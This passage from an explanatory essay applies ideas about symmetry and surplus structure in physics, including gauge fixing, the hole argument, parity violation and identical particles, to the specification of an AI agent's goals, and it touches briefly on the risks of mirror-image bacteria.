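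| View | Problem with a goal about a bare event |
|---|---|
| Relationalism or sophisticated substantivalism | It gives different utilities to two descriptions of the same situation |
| Substantivalism that accepts the indeterminism | It is meaningful, but the laws do not determine whether an action achieves it |
| Metric essentialism | The event does not exist in the spacetimes that would result from some of the agent's other options |
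| Weatherall's view | Naming the event adds structure to the theory, and the enlarged theory is indeterministic |

Metric essentialism allows only one of the two hole models to represent a possible world, but this doesn't rescue the goal. An agent has to compare actions, and actions that move mass differently produce different geometries. On Maudlin's view these are different spacetimes with different points, so *p* can belong to at most one of them. To apply the goal to the others, the agent would have to look for the event most like *p*, which requires describing *p*.

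Weatherall's view counts the two hole models as the same, but this does not help an agent whose utility function treats *p* as special. Such an agent is using models with a marked event, and an isomorphism between these models must send the marked event to itself. The isometry that connects the two hole models moves *p*, so with *p* marked they are no longer isomorphic, although their pasts are identical. The agent has turned a deterministic theory into something like Belot's theory of blips.

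The choice of view does affect what the agent loses by giving up the goal. If Leibniz equivalence is true, the agent loses nothing, because the goal never distinguished two situations. If there are separate worlds that differ only in which event is which, the agent gives up a real preference, but one it could not have planned to satisfy.

A goal about relations can still fail to pick out exactly one event. A clock might stop before noon or pass noon twice, so the designer should specify what counts as success in such cases. There may also be several physical reference systems. Bamonti and Gomes (2024), in *The Hole Argument for Reference Frames*, argue that the freedom to choose one creates a new possible threat to determinism. For an agent, "noon by the ship's clock" and "noon by the station's clock" are different goals if the clocks drift apart, just as "opposite the box" and "one room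 clockwise of the lamp" were on the ring.

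## Removing, fixing or keeping surplus structure

If a symmetry connects two descriptions of the same situation, whatever differs between them is surplus structure. Physicists can merge all the descriptions in an orbit into one (quotienting, or reduction), use a rule to choose one from each orbit (gauge fixing), or keep them all and count them as the same possibility (sophistication). An agent whose world model has surplus structure can treat its utility function in the same three ways. Jenner and colleagues have applied gauge fixing to reward functions, but the other applications to goals described here are analogies with physics.

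### A utility function that depends on the gauge

The magnetic field B has a strength and a direction at each point. Physicists often calculate with a second field, the vector potential A, and obtain B from the equation B = ∇ × A. The right-hand side is the curl of A, which measures how strongly A circulates around each point. For fields that do not change with time, the gauge transformation described earlier replaces

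A with A + ∇λ,

where λ is any smooth function of position and ∇λ is its slope. A slope never circulates, so its curl is zero and B stays the same.

A cylinder of radius 1 and height 1 contains a uniform magnetic field of strength 1 along its axis. The potentials A₁ = (0, *x*, 0) and A₂ = (−*y*/2, *x*/2, 0) both describe this field, and adding the gradient of −*xy*/2 to A₁ gives A₂. We can compare a utility function that adds up |A|² over the cylinder with one that adds up |B|².

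| Utility function | Value using A₁ | Value using A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| ∫\|A\|² | π/4, about 0.79 | π/8, about 0.39 |
| ∫\|B\|² | π | π |

The utility function built on A gives two values to one situation. An agent maximising it could raise it without limit by choosing ever steeper functions λ, without changing anything in the cylinder. The utility function built on B does not have this problem.

### Quotienting and the Aharonov–Bohm effect

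An agent that quotients its model merges the states in each orbit into a single state and defines its utility on the merged states. This is straightforward in a finite world model whose symmetries leave the actions fixed. For any given action, all states in the same orbit have the same probability of moving to a particular orbit, so the transition probabilities between merged states are well defined. A utility function carries over unchanged if it is invariant, meaning that it assigns the same value to every state in an orbit, and otherwise it has no counterpart in the merged model.

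In a field theory, physicists need a list of invariant quantities to describe the orbits. *Sophistication about Symmetries* (Dewar 2019) sets out what a reduced theory written in these quantities requires. The list must be complete, meaning that if two models agree on every quantity in it, a symmetry connects them. The reduced theory must also allow exactly the combinations of values that the original theory allowed. Dewar calls these last requirements the "Goldilocks conditions" because the reduced theory must have neither too many models nor too few.

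The Aharonov–Bohm effect shows that listing the value of B at every point can leave out something measurable about magnetism. When a current flows through a solenoid, which is a long coil of wire, there is a magnetic field inside the coil but almost none outside. Suppose we put the coil between the two halves of a split electron beam like 't Hooft's, which meet at a screen and produce stripes. In 1959 Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm predicted that turning on the current would move the stripes, even if the electrons never entered the region with the field. Experiments later confirmed this.

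Outside the coil, B is zero but A is not. When a particle of charge *q* travels along a path, A changes its phase by *q*/ħ times the total of A along the path, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The current therefore changes the phase difference between the two routes by

(*q*/ħ) ∮ A · d*x*,

where the integral goes once around the coil. The integral equals the magnetic flux through the coil, which is the field strength inside multiplied by the cross-sectional area. For electrons, a flux of about 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers makes the bright and dark stripes swap places. A gauge transformation can't alter the integral, because λ returns to its starting value after a full circuit and its rises and falls cancel.

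Doubling that flux brings the stripes back to where they were, because it shifts the phase by a whole turn. The experiment therefore measures the holonomy of the loop, exp((*iq*/ħ) ∮ A · d*x*), which whole turns leave unchanged. Dewar points out that if a region has a hole, the field values throughout the region do not determine the holonomies. The set of all holonomies is complete, but he says it is an open question whether anyone can write down equations for holonomies that satisfy the Goldilocks conditions.

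The same omission could leave an agent unable to express its goal. Suppose the agent models only the space outside the coil and wants the middle of the screen to be dark. If its quotient records only B, every current produces the same state, "no field", whether or not the middle is dark. The agent can express its goal if the quotient also records the holonomy around the coil. As in the ring with a box, an agent should merge descriptions of the whole model rather than remove surplus structure from each part separately.

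Even a complete quotient doesn't specify how to match the parts of two situations. Gomes illustrates this with two globes, one showing the ancient supercontinent Pangaea and one showing the continents today. If we ignore rotations, we can tell that the globes differ, but we can't tell how far any place has moved until we choose something to hold still. By analogy, an agent that wants to disturb the world as little as possible needs more than a quotient, because it also has to decide which parts of one outcome correspond to which parts of another.

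### Gauge fixing

Instead of discarding A, we can choose one potential from each orbit and evaluate the utility function there. For the total of |A|², an obvious rule is to choose the potential that makes the total as small as possible. We can find it by expanding the square:

∫|A + ∇λ|² = ∫|A|² + 2∫A · ∇λ + ∫|∇λ|².

If the divergence ∇ · A is zero everywhere and A never points across the boundary of the region, integration by parts shows that the middle term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so no gauge transformation can reduce the total. Physicists call the condition ∇ · A = 0 the Coulomb gauge. In the cylinder, both of our potentials satisfy it, but A₁ crosses the curved wall while A₂ runs parallel to it. The smallest total is therefore π/8, which A₂ gives.

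This number is invariant, because we reach the same minimum from any potential in the orbit. But it depends on the rule. If we had instead required A to have no *x*-component and to be zero wherever *x* = 0, we would have chosen A₁ and got π/4. That rule would also remove the dependence on gauge, but it singles out a direction in space, so turning the whole apparatus could change the utility.

The Coulomb rule treats all directions alike, but it produces a utility function that few designers would choose on purpose. For a field that fades away at large distances in unbounded space, the minimum is

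(1/4π) ∬ B(*x*) · B(*y*) / |*x* − *y*|,

where *x* and *y* each range over all of space. The utility depends on how the field at each point lines up with the field at every other point, and nearby points count for more. A designer who only wanted a weak magnetic field should use ∫|B|² instead.

Jenner and colleagues use a similar rule to choose one reward function from each set connected by potential shaping. They give every possible transition a weight and choose the reward function with the smallest weighted sum of squared rewards. They prove that this function is also the only one in the set with zero divergence. In their calculus, the divergence at a state is the weighted reward for leaving it minus the discount factor γ times the weighted reward for entering it.

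In the earlier ring, each clockwise step earned 1 and each anticlockwise step 0. With equal weights, the method chooses a reward function that gives 1/2 for a clockwise step and −1/2 for an anticlockwise one, whether we start from the original rewards or the shaped ones. If clockwise steps have three times the weight, the values are 1/4 and −3/4. A clockwise step is still better by 1, so the best policy doesn't change, but the weights do affect the measured distance between reward functions. Jenner and colleagues therefore keep the weights explicit, and note that in a continuous model even "equal weights" would depend on how we parameterise the states and actions.

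Their rule is harmless because the redundancy is in the reward function, and every candidate gives the same best policies. When the redundancy is in the world model, such a rule can determine the goal. In the ring with a box, an agent could make "be in room 0" invariant by rotating every state until it meets some condition and then checking whether the agent is in room 0.

| Rule | Resulting goal |
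|---|---|
| Rotate until the box is in room 0 | Be where the box is |
| Rotate until the box is in room 2 | Be opposite the box |
| Rotate until the agent is in room 0 | Every state counts as success |

All three goals pass the invariance test, so choosing a rule is another way of choosing an anchor and needs the same kind of justification. Gomes makes a parallel point about gauge-fixing rules in physics. Such a rule turns a label into a description, such as "the curvature where a certain field has a certain value", and different rules produce different but equally complete sets of invariant quantities. Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer one rule. In his thesis, Gomes presents a choice of gauge that corresponds to a physically natural way of splitting the electric field, and argues that this choice undermines the usual view of gauge choices as arbitrary or merely convenient.

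### The Gribov obstruction

A rule that works for some states may fail for others. In 1978 the physicist Vladimir Gribov found that in theories like that of the strong nuclear force, the Coulomb gauge picks more than one representative from some orbits. Electromagnetism in ordinary space does not have this problem. In general, according to Gomes, no single rule can choose exactly one representative from every orbit, because of the shape of the space of orbits. He compares a rule to a chart that covers only part of the space.

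A simpler example shows how the shape of a space can prevent a continuous choice. Suppose we want a rule that labels one of two identical points in a plane "first", based only on where the points are now, and that switches the label to the other point only when it must. Now suppose the points are at opposite ends of a rod, which makes a half turn about its middle. The points have swapped places, so the arrangement is the same as at the start and the rule must label the same location "first". But if the label had stayed with one point throughout, it would now be at the other location. Any such rule must therefore switch the label from one point to the other at some moment during the turn.

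Suppose the leftmost end of a rod counts as the first point, and the utility is the height of that point. If the rod has length 2 and its middle is at height 0, the utility jumps between −1 and 1 as the rod rotates through the vertical. An agent with this utility function would put great effort into moving the rod very slightly, and a tiny measurement error could reverse its judgement. The problem does not arise on a line, because two points on a line cannot swap places without meeting.

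A utility function that uses such labels avoids a jump only if it assigns both labellings the same utility wherever the rule switches between them. "The height of the higher point" and "the average height of the two points" both meet this condition, but neither needs labels. The agent could also use different rules for different arrangements, but it would then have to make sure that they gave the same utility wherever it changed from one to another.

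### Sophistication

Dewar proposed sophistication as an alternative to reduction. We keep the original equations but reinterpret the objects they describe, so that models related by a symmetry become isomorphic. In electrostatics, for example, adding the same constant to the electric potential everywhere makes no physical difference, but in the usual formulation it changes which points have potential zero. Dewar replaces the number line, from which the potential takes its values, with a line that has distances and a direction but no zero. Differences in potential still make sense, so the equations still work, and adding a constant is now an automorphism of the line.

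For electromagnetism as a whole, he attaches a circle to each point of spacetime, forming a principal bundle. The potential becomes a connection, which specifies how to carry a position on one circle to the neighbouring circles. A gauge transformation rotates the circles by different amounts, which Chen compares to twisting a Slinky. If we carry a position around a solenoid and back to the original circle, it may return rotated by an angle that represents the holonomy. Twisting the circles doesn't change this angle. The sophisticated theory therefore includes the Aharonov–Bohm effect even if its spacetime has a hole where the solenoid should be.

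Dewar gives two reasons for preferring this to reduction. One is that reduced theories are hard to find, as the open question about holonomies illustrates. The other is that they can lose explanations. If B is the curl of A, it follows mathematically that magnetic field lines never begin or end. A theory that contains only B has to add this as a separate law.

Dewar also explains that when we adopt a sophisticated theory, we give up any fact about which value of the potential in one possible world is the same as a given value in another. This parallels a common response to the hole argument, the view that spacetime points have no identity beyond their place in the pattern of fields. Different values within a single world are still different.

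Dewar uses the term "internal sophistication" for finding a suitable structure, such as the line without a zero. He also allows a shortcut, external sophistication, in which we declare that the symmetries count as isomorphisms. This method is always available, and he admits that it might seem "far too easy".

### Objections to the shortcut

Many critics agree that external sophistication is too easy. Chen reports that it has drawn heavy criticism, and that Martens and Read find it opaque and even contradictory. Two models with different structures are not isomorphic, and declaring that they are does not reveal what they have in common. The line without a zero and the bundle of circles don't answer this objection, because in both cases someone had to find the new structure.

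Møller-Nielsen holds that a symmetry motivates us to look for a clear account of what the related models share, but that we may treat the models as representing the same situation only once we have that account. Dewar is willing to treat them that way from the start.

In *Same-diff?*, Gomes accepts that the shortcut needs justification and proposes three requirements for sophistication:

- The symmetries must come from the automorphisms of some natural geometric structure.
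- We must be able to state axioms for that structure in terms of the theory's basic physical concepts.
- The automorphisms must correspond to changes between physical coordinate systems or reference frames.

Gomes argues that general relativity and the gauge theories of particle physics meet all three. If he is right, the objection does not affect the best-known cases, but it still applies to any symmetry for which nobody has found such a structure. He also acknowledges a separate objection from Belot, who argues that physicists sometimes take isomorphic models to represent different situations.

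Chen defends sophistication in another way, using category theory to make the shortcut rigorous. Chen describes a class of algebraic models in which a mathematical procedure reveals the structure that the symmetries preserve, and also points out that reduced theories still have surplus structure. A theory that contains only the electromagnetic field still has many isomorphic models, because we can move the whole field to different points of spacetime. The theory removes gauge freedom but handles the freedom to move points in the sophisticated way. This fits the approach of March and Read (2025), who define the difference between reduction and sophistication relative to a map between theories and a chosen set of symmetries.

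The analogue of sophistication for an agent is to keep its original world model and accept only utility functions that pass the invariance test. The agent can still use A for predictions, but its utility may depend only on quantities such as B and the holonomies. It does not have to build a new model or choose a representative.

The critics' objection has an analogue for goals. If a designer has written the goal "keep the total of |A|² small", declaring the gauge meaningless shows that the goal is flawed but does not repair it. The designer might have wanted a weak magnetic field, a small flux through the coil, or something else that the model leaves out. Møller-Nielsen's caution therefore seems right here, and the agent should find out what the goal was meant to track before discarding it.

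### Gomes's criterion

Physicists sometimes ignore a symmetry and sometimes devote whole chapters to it. Gomes tries to explain the difference with a criterion he calls background-relative sophistication. Every formulation of a theory has some structure that is fixed in all its models, and a symmetry meets the criterion if it is an automorphism of that fixed background. We have to use the background that physicists actually hold fixed when they work with that formulation, because the criterion would not be a real test if we could pick any background that makes the symmetry pass.

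To test the criterion, Gomes examined a small set of standard textbooks and lecture notes on general relativity and gauge theory, thirteen of which he names. He made four checks:

- whether the symmetry appears repeatedly in the index and chapter headings
- whether important derivations use it as a substantial step
- whether the book introduces special tools to handle it, such as gauge-fixing conditions
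- whether the book uses it to explain why a simpler argument fails

Diffeomorphism symmetry hardly appears in most of general relativity, because the only fixed structure in the equations is the smooth manifold of events, and every diffeomorphism is an automorphism of that manifold. Gauge symmetry also hardly appears in books that use circle bundles or their generalisations. The cases where these symmetries are prominent fit the criterion.

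| Setting where books handle the symmetry explicitly | What the formulation adds or holds fixed | Why the symmetry fails the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak gravity | A flat spacetime, with gravity as a small disturbance on it | Most diffeomorphisms do not preserve the flat geometry |
| Predicting the future from initial data | A slice of spacetime at one time | Most diffeomorphisms move the slice |
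| Gravity as the evolution of space over time | A division of spacetime into slices | Tilting the slices changes the division |
| Electromagnetism with potentials | Regions of spacetime and the mathematical space of potentials | Adding ∇λ neither moves points nor rescales values |

Gravity, when described as space evolving over time, is an especially good test because it contains both kinds of symmetry. Sliding points around within a slice preserves the division into slices and satisfies the criterion, while tilting the slices does neither. The two also behave differently mathematically. Still, the sample is small, and Gomes both proposed the criterion and judged the books. He calls it a hypothesis rather than a final definition of sophistication.

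He also identifies two kinds of task that make symmetry explicit even when the criterion holds. One is comparing many models at once, as quantum theory does. One common method adds up contributions from all possible field configurations, and the sum diverges if it counts every member of an orbit separately. Physicists therefore use gauge fixing to count each orbit once. The other is joining the descriptions of two regions, as with the two halves of the electron beam.

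By analogy, an agent can usually leave a symmetry implicit if its utility function judges each outcome separately and uses only quantities that the symmetry preserves. A goal that refers to room 0 by its label is like the flat spacetime in the theory of weak gravity. Rotations are still symmetries of the laws, but they do not preserve the fixed room that the goal refers to. Goals that compare outcomes also need explicit treatment, because the agent must decide which parts of one outcome correspond to which parts of another.

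### Comparing the treatments

The entries below about utility functions are analogies, except that Jenner and colleagues have worked out gauge fixing for rewards.

| Treatment | What it costs | What it can lose | When it suits a utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotienting | A complete list of invariant quantities, and new laws for them | Holonomies and other relations, if the list is incomplete; explanations; a way to match parts of different outcomes | The model is small enough to compute its orbits, and the goal is already invariant |
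| Gauge fixing | A rule, and a reason for choosing it | The intended goal, if the rule is arbitrary; continuity, if no rule works everywhere; other symmetries that the rule breaks | The designer can name a physical reference, such as the box, or the redundancy is only in the reward |
| Sophistication | An invariance test for every proposed utility function, and an account of what symmetric states share | Any goal that depends on the surplus structure, with no replacement for it | The original variables are useful for prediction, and the goal judges each outcome separately |

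## Translating preferences about left and right

An agent that runs a screw factory has the goal "make right-handed screws". A right-handed screw moves away from you when you turn it clockwise. The agent's world model describes the thread as the curve (cos *t*, sin *t*, *ct*) with *c* positive. This curve is a right-handed thread only if the model's axes are right-handed, meaning the thumb, index finger and middle finger of a right hand can point along *x*, *y* and *z*. With left-handed axes, the same formula describes a left-handed thread.

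The agent then adopts a model that records only the distances between things. The distance between two points on the thread whose values of *t* differ by *u* is √(2 − 2 cos *u* + *c*²*u*²). Replacing *c* with −*c* reverses the thread's handedness without changing any of these distances. If the new model's laws also treat left and right alike, reflecting everything is a symmetry. Rotations and shifts leave the goal unchanged, but a reflection changes it. The goal therefore has two translations, and the agent could make either kind of screw.

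### Kant's hands

Immanuel Kant drew attention to such mirror-image pairs in 1768 and called them incongruent counterparts. A left hand and a right hand can have the same shape and size, yet a right hand does not fit a left glove. No turning or sliding will make one hand fill the space that the other occupied. A ball has no incongruent counterpart, because it matches its own reflection.

Kant imagined that the first thing ever created was a single hand. He thought it would have to be either a left or a right hand, even though the distances between its parts would be the same in both cases. He concluded that the difference lies in the hand's relation to absolute space, which exists independently of the things in it.

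*Through the Looking Glass and What Immanuel Found There* (Huggett 2024) defends the more common view that a hand is left or right because of how it fits other handed things. Fit divides hands and gloves into two classes, and we call one "left" by convention. A lone hand has nothing to fit, so it is neither left nor right. Kant objected that it would then fit equally well on either side of a human body. Huggett answers that if a body appeared, the lone hand would match one of its hands, but nothing about the lone hand has to determine which. Similarly, the shapes of the hand and the body don't determine how far apart they will be.

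We can express this view in numbers. Mark four points *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* on a hand, not all in one plane, and calculate

V = (*b* − *a*) · [(*c* − *a*) × (*d* − *a*)].

A reflection changes the sign of V but not its size. If we also calculate V for a screw, reflecting everything changes the sign of both values, so their product stays the same. A goal about the sign of the product therefore passes the invariance test, while a goal about the sign of the screw's V fails it.

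The sign of the product still depends on the order in which we label the points, and that order is a convention. Huggett makes a similar point about ordinary language. We call a screw right-handed if it advances towards the thumb when we turn it the way the fingers of a right hand curl, but we could have adopted the opposite rule. The agent has to carry this rule into its new model along with the goal.

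The simplest solution is to keep a right-handed screw on the workbench. If both models represent it, "make screws that match the sample" has one translation, for the same reason as "be where the box is" on the ring. *Mirroring as an A Priori Symmetry* (Saunders, 2007) describes a similar test, called a Cinderella experiment, in which an apparatus rings a bell if a foot fits a shoe. The mirrored apparatus also rings its bell for the mirrored foot.

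The agent also needs some asymmetry of its own. Huggett imagines a person with a perfectly mirror-symmetric body and brain who has to say which hand a light is shining on. If the laws of nature are deterministic and treat left and right alike, lighting the left hand and lighting the right hand produce mirror-image brain processes. If thoughts depend only on how the parts of the brain are arranged relative to one another, the person has the same thought both times, so one of the two answers is wrong. Similarly, a perfectly symmetric robot could not reliably make right-handed screws. It would need something like a mark on one arm or an asymmetric record in its memory.

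### The Ozma problem

Without a shared sample, the agent faces the Ozma problem, which the science writer Martin Gardner posed in 1964 and named after a project that listened for radio signals from other civilisations. The problem is to explain "left" to distant aliens by sending pulses, when there is no object that both we and they can observe. We can't send a circularly polarised wave, which twists as it travels, because the wave would itself be a shared handed object.

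Scientific American's *A Galactic Challenge* shows how a detailed blueprint can leave handedness unspecified. Aliens send us the coordinates of every part of a spacecraft that must fly in a right-handed corkscrew, because a left-handed one would destroy it. We don't know whether the aliens' axes are right-handed like ours, and if they aren't, we will build the craft's mirror image.

Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge, Part II* recounts a 1964 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman described a similar telephone call with an alien. We can tell the alien how tall we are by comparison with a hydrogen atom, which is the same size everywhere. But it is harder to explain what we mean when we say that the heart is on the left. We could try to define left using the direction in which beet sugar rotates polarised light, but the alien has no beets, and life on its planet may use the mirror-image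 form of the sugar.

We cannot use magnets to explain to the alien which side is left. When a current flows through a wire above a compass needle, the needle's north end swings to one side. But "north end" means the end that points towards the Arctic, and the alien has no Arctic. We could instead define the north end by the direction of the current in a coil, but that definition uses a right-hand rule, so the alien would already need to know which hand is the right one. Textbooks use one right-hand rule to find the magnetic field of a current and another to find the force that the field exerts. If we use the left hand for both, the field reverses but the force does not, so parallel currents attract each other whichever hand we use.

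We can't use a gyroscope to explain left and right to the alien either. A spinning wheel supported at one end of its axle swings slowly around instead of falling. If it spins anticlockwise as seen from the free end, it swings anticlockwise as seen from above. In a mirror both motions are clockwise, which the laws of mechanics also allow. We could tell the alien that the two motions are in the same direction, but not whether that direction is clockwise or anticlockwise.

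### Wu's cobalt-60 experiment

Until 1956, most physicists assumed that every law of nature held equally well in a mirror, a property called parity conservation. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang reviewed the evidence and found that experiments had neither confirmed nor refuted it for the weak interaction, the force responsible for some kinds of radioactive decay. Chien-Shiung Wu tested it that year with a team at the US National Bureau of Standards.

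The experimenters used cobalt-60, whose nuclei spin and give off electrons when they decay. They put a layer of it 0.05 millimetres thick on a crystal and cooled it to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, so that heat would not disturb the spins. A coil lined up the spins along a vertical axis, and a detector above the cobalt counted electrons. Other detectors measured gamma rays, whose uneven spread showed how well the nuclei were aligned. They then reversed the current in the coil and repeated the measurements.

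Reversing the current sets up the experiment as it would appear in a vertical mirror beside the apparatus. The mirror reverses the current and the spins, but electrons that fly upwards still fly upwards in the reflection. If the laws held equally well in the mirror, both directions of current would therefore produce the same upward count.

The counts were different. Physicists define the direction of a spin as the way a right-handed screw would advance if it turned with the nucleus. At an angle θ to this direction, the emission rate was roughly proportional to 1 − 0.25 cos θ, so about 1.7 times as many electrons went against the spin as along it. The asymmetry faded as the crystal warmed and the nuclei lost their alignment. After corrections for imperfect alignment, the electrons' speed and electrons that bounced off the crystal, the asymmetry was about as large as possible.

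We can now answer the aliens. If they stand on the side of the cobalt that receives more electrons and face the cobalt, the nuclei are turning clockwise. They can work out which way the nuclei turn from the current in the coil, because electromagnetism links the two in the same way in a mirror. A right-handed screw moves away from them when they turn it in the same direction as the nuclei.

The laws therefore supply cobalt-60 as an anchor. The agent still needs an observation that connects this anchor to the goal, such as a comparison between the decay and a screw that it knows to be right-handed. Saunders points out that the aliens need an observation too. They can learn which way "left" is from the laws and our message, but they have to look at their own limbs to find out which one matches our left hand.

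### Antimatter, kaons and the direction of time

Feynman warned that this answer could fail if the alien were made of antimatter. The nuclei of antimatter cobalt give off positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons, which mostly fly along the direction of the spin instead of against it. The alien could therefore follow our instructions perfectly and still swap left and right. Feynman joked that if the alien held out its left hand when we met, we should not shake it, because matter and antimatter destroy each other on contact.

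Telling the alien to use ordinary matter doesn't help, because "matter" is our name for whatever we are made of. "Positive" and "negative" charge are also conventional names. CP, short for charge and parity, is the transformation that reflects everything and swaps matter with antimatter. If CP were an exact symmetry of the laws, the Ozma problem would have no solution that worked for every alien.

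CP symmetry is not exact. In 1964 James Christenson, James Cronin, Val Fitch and René Turlay studied neutral kaons, unstable particles that come in a short-lived and a long-lived form. They found that about one in 500 of the long-lived kaons decayed into two pions, which exact CP symmetry would forbid.

We can use another decay to tell the alien how to distinguish matter from antimatter. The long-lived neutral kaon can decay into a pion, a neutrino or antineutrino, and either an electron or a positron. Positrons are slightly more common, with about 1,007 for every 1,000 electrons, an asymmetry of 0.33%. The alien can identify the kaon by its lifetime and then count the two kinds of light charged particle. If its own atoms contain the rarer kind, it is made of matter, as we are. Otherwise, it is made of antimatter and has to reverse the left and right it gets from the cobalt experiment.

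*Observation of charge-parity symmetry breaking in baryon decays* (2025) reports CP violation in baryons, the family of particles that includes protons and neutrons. Physicists had previously observed it only in mesons, the family that includes kaons. The LHCb team at CERN found a difference of about 2.5% between the rates at which a heavy baryon and its antimatter partner decay in a particular way. This gives the alien another way to check which kind of matter it is made of, but it could already do so with kaons.

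The remaining combined transformation, CPT, reflects everything, exchanges matter with antimatter and reverses the direction of time. Experiments have found no violation of it, and a theorem shows that it is a symmetry of any quantum field theory that satisfies special relativity and a few other standard assumptions. A mirrored alien made of antimatter and living backwards in time would therefore get the same results as we do from experiments on cobalt and kaons. This ambiguity is unlikely to matter in practice, because an alien that answers our messages after receiving them experiences time in the same direction as we do.

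| What the model includes | Symmetry that still exchanges left and right | What else the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity and electromagnetism | Reflection | Which kind of screw a sample is |
| The above and cobalt-60 decay | Reflection with matter and antimatter exchanged | Which kind of matter it is using |
| The above and kaon decay | Reflection with matter and antimatter exchanged and time reversed | Which direction of time is the future |

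The agent in the factory is better off than the alien because it can use the same cobalt that its designers used, and it can tell from its memories which events came first.

### Is handedness a relation?

The cobalt experiment might seem to prove Kant right. The philosopher John Earman argued that if left-handed and right-handed things behave differently, there must be a real difference between left and right that relations of fit cannot express.

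In *How to Be a Relationalist*, Dasgupta (2020) explains a reply using an imaginary example from Pooley. Suppose matter consists of tiny hand-shaped particles called handrons, and left-handed handrons change colour when they collide but right-handed ones don't. Someone who believes only in relations can restate the law: handrons behave alike if they match each other and differently if they don't.

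In a world with only two matching handrons that are about to collide, this version of the law implies that either both will change colour or neither will, but it doesn't determine which. It also makes a handron's behaviour depend on collisions that may happen thousands of miles away. Pooley (2001), in *Handedness, parity violation, and the reality of space*, accepts that a relational account of such laws is possible but considers this non-locality a drawback. Dasgupta thinks the law's incompleteness and its non-locality are both virtues.

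*Reflections on parity nonconservation* argues that laws that violate parity require an orientation of spacetime, in effect a standard of handedness at every point. But *Kant's hands and Earman's pions* argues that believing in absolute space gives no real advantage in explaining such laws.

Saunders thinks the choice of orientation makes no physical difference. When Wolfgang Pauli heard about the violation of parity, he joked that God is weakly left-handed, but Saunders would rather say that one of God's hands is weaker than the other. If we reflect the cobalt, our hands and the equations together, we get the same theory in different coordinates. But the laws do forbid reversing some handed things relative to others.

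He suggests certain molecules as a standard of handedness, because the weak interaction gives their two mirror-image forms slightly different energies. Cobalt is a far more practical standard because this energy difference is so small. By the formula he quotes, it would be about 10⁻²¹ electronvolts for one sulphur compound, while the typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 0.025 electronvolts.

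The agent can make screws without settling this debate, because all sides agree that screws can match or fail to match hands, nuts and decaying nuclei. The sides differ only over a goal such as "make screws that are right-handed in themselves, whatever they match". No test could show whether the agent had achieved that goal, because a world with everything reversed, including every decay, would look the same from the inside.

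### Why the designer wanted right-handed screws

The agent can use cobalt to learn which screws its designer called right-handed, but not why the designer wanted them. The designer may have wanted a handedness fixed by the laws of nature, or one fixed by its relation to our bodies and tools. Every right-handed screw the factory has made may have satisfied both preferences, in which case past behaviour can't show which one the designer had.

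Suppose the factory receives an order from a space station where every nut has a left-handed thread. An agent following "Match the cobalt" would make right-handed screws, which would not fit, while an agent following "Fit the customer's nuts" would make left-handed ones. Most designers would want screws that fit. But a physicist who orders a handed molecule to measure the effect of the weak interaction cares about its handedness relative to the laws of physics, and would not want its mirror image just because someone had mirrored the laboratory's tools.

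Some preferences depend on another relation, such as the one between a screw's thread and the forces that turn it. The left pedal of a bicycle has a left-handed thread so that pedalling does not unscrew it. An agent that treated "right-handed" as the real goal would make a left pedal that worked loose.

We can distinguish these possibilities by asking the designer which screws they would want if all the nuts and tools were reversed but cobalt decayed as before. If nobody can answer, the agent can usually carry on, because in ordinary conditions the same screw satisfies both versions of the goal. It should ask again when the two versions require different screws.

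### Mirror life

Confusing these goals could be disastrous in biology. The Naked Scientists' *Mirror life and backward biology* explains that life on Earth uses left-handed proteins and right-handed genetic molecules, but that chemists can make their mirror images in the laboratory. According to the London Review of Books' *If life went widdershins*, nothing in physics or chemistry seems to rule out whole organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

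In the 1890s the chemist Emil Fischer worked out how the shapes of many sugars were related, but he could not tell which of two mirror-image sets of shapes was the real one, so he guessed. In 1951 Johannes Bijvoet used X-rays to show that the guess was right. For the roughly sixty years in between, chemists could pursue goals about which molecules had the same handedness without knowing whether any of them was left-handed or right-handed.

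If we reflected the whole biosphere, life would go on almost exactly as before. Mirror cows would digest mirror grass, and mirror immune systems would fight mirror bacteria. Only the weak interaction would make a difference, and its effect on molecules is tiny.

A single mirror bacterium in our own biosphere would be very different. Many immune defences depend on recognising the shapes of bacterial molecules or on enzymes cutting up bacterial proteins, and these might fail against reversed molecules. The viruses that infect bacteria and the microbes that eat them depend on matching shapes too. The mirror bacterium would be unable to digest much of our food, but it could live on nutrients that have no handedness. Mirror cyanobacteria would need only such nutrients and light. Some ordinary bacteria can digest mirror-image glucose, so a mirror version of one of them could digest ordinary glucose.

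In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of these dangers in the journal *Science* and published a technical report of about 300 pages. Some had previously worked towards making mirror cells. The group thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away but could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Scientists and policy specialists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the risks.

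Researchers disagree about how far restrictions should go. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in 2025 against stopping research on mirror-image molecules. That research is still very far from producing a living cell. The molecules can't reproduce on their own, and they could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

An agent that protects human health must therefore consider the handedness of individual organisms. If its model recorded only the distances between the parts of each organism, an ordinary bacterium and its mirror image would look the same, and the agent might treat them as equally safe. The wording of a safety rule also matters. "Do not create bacteria with right-handed amino acids" and "do not create bacteria whose amino acids are the mirror image of those around them" forbid the same thing on Earth today. In a sealed mirror biosphere,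 the first rule would forbid the native bacteria and allow the dangerous left-handed ones.

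## Translating preferences about particular individuals

Suppose an agent's world model contains two electrons, numbered 1 and 2, and two boxes, A and B. The agent wants electron 1 to be in box A. All electrons have the same mass, charge and other permanent properties, so swapping the two is a symmetry of the model. The swap turns "1 in A and 2 in B" into "2 in A and 1 in B", but the agent values these two states differently. By the counting formula, the goal has two translations into another model that numbers its electrons. If the new model is quantum mechanics, the goal has no translation, because no measurement can determine which electron is which.

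### Counting the states of two particles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) uses two boxes to show how quantum particles differ from classical ones. Quantum particles come in two main kinds, bosons (such as photons) and fermions (such as electrons). The table assumes that the states in each row are equally likely and that a particle has only one possible state in each box.

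| Particles | Possible states | Chance of one in each box |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled classical particles | 4: both in A; both in B; 1 in A and 2 in B; 2 in A and 1 in B | 1/2 |
| Bosons | 3: both in A; both in B; one in each | 1/3 |
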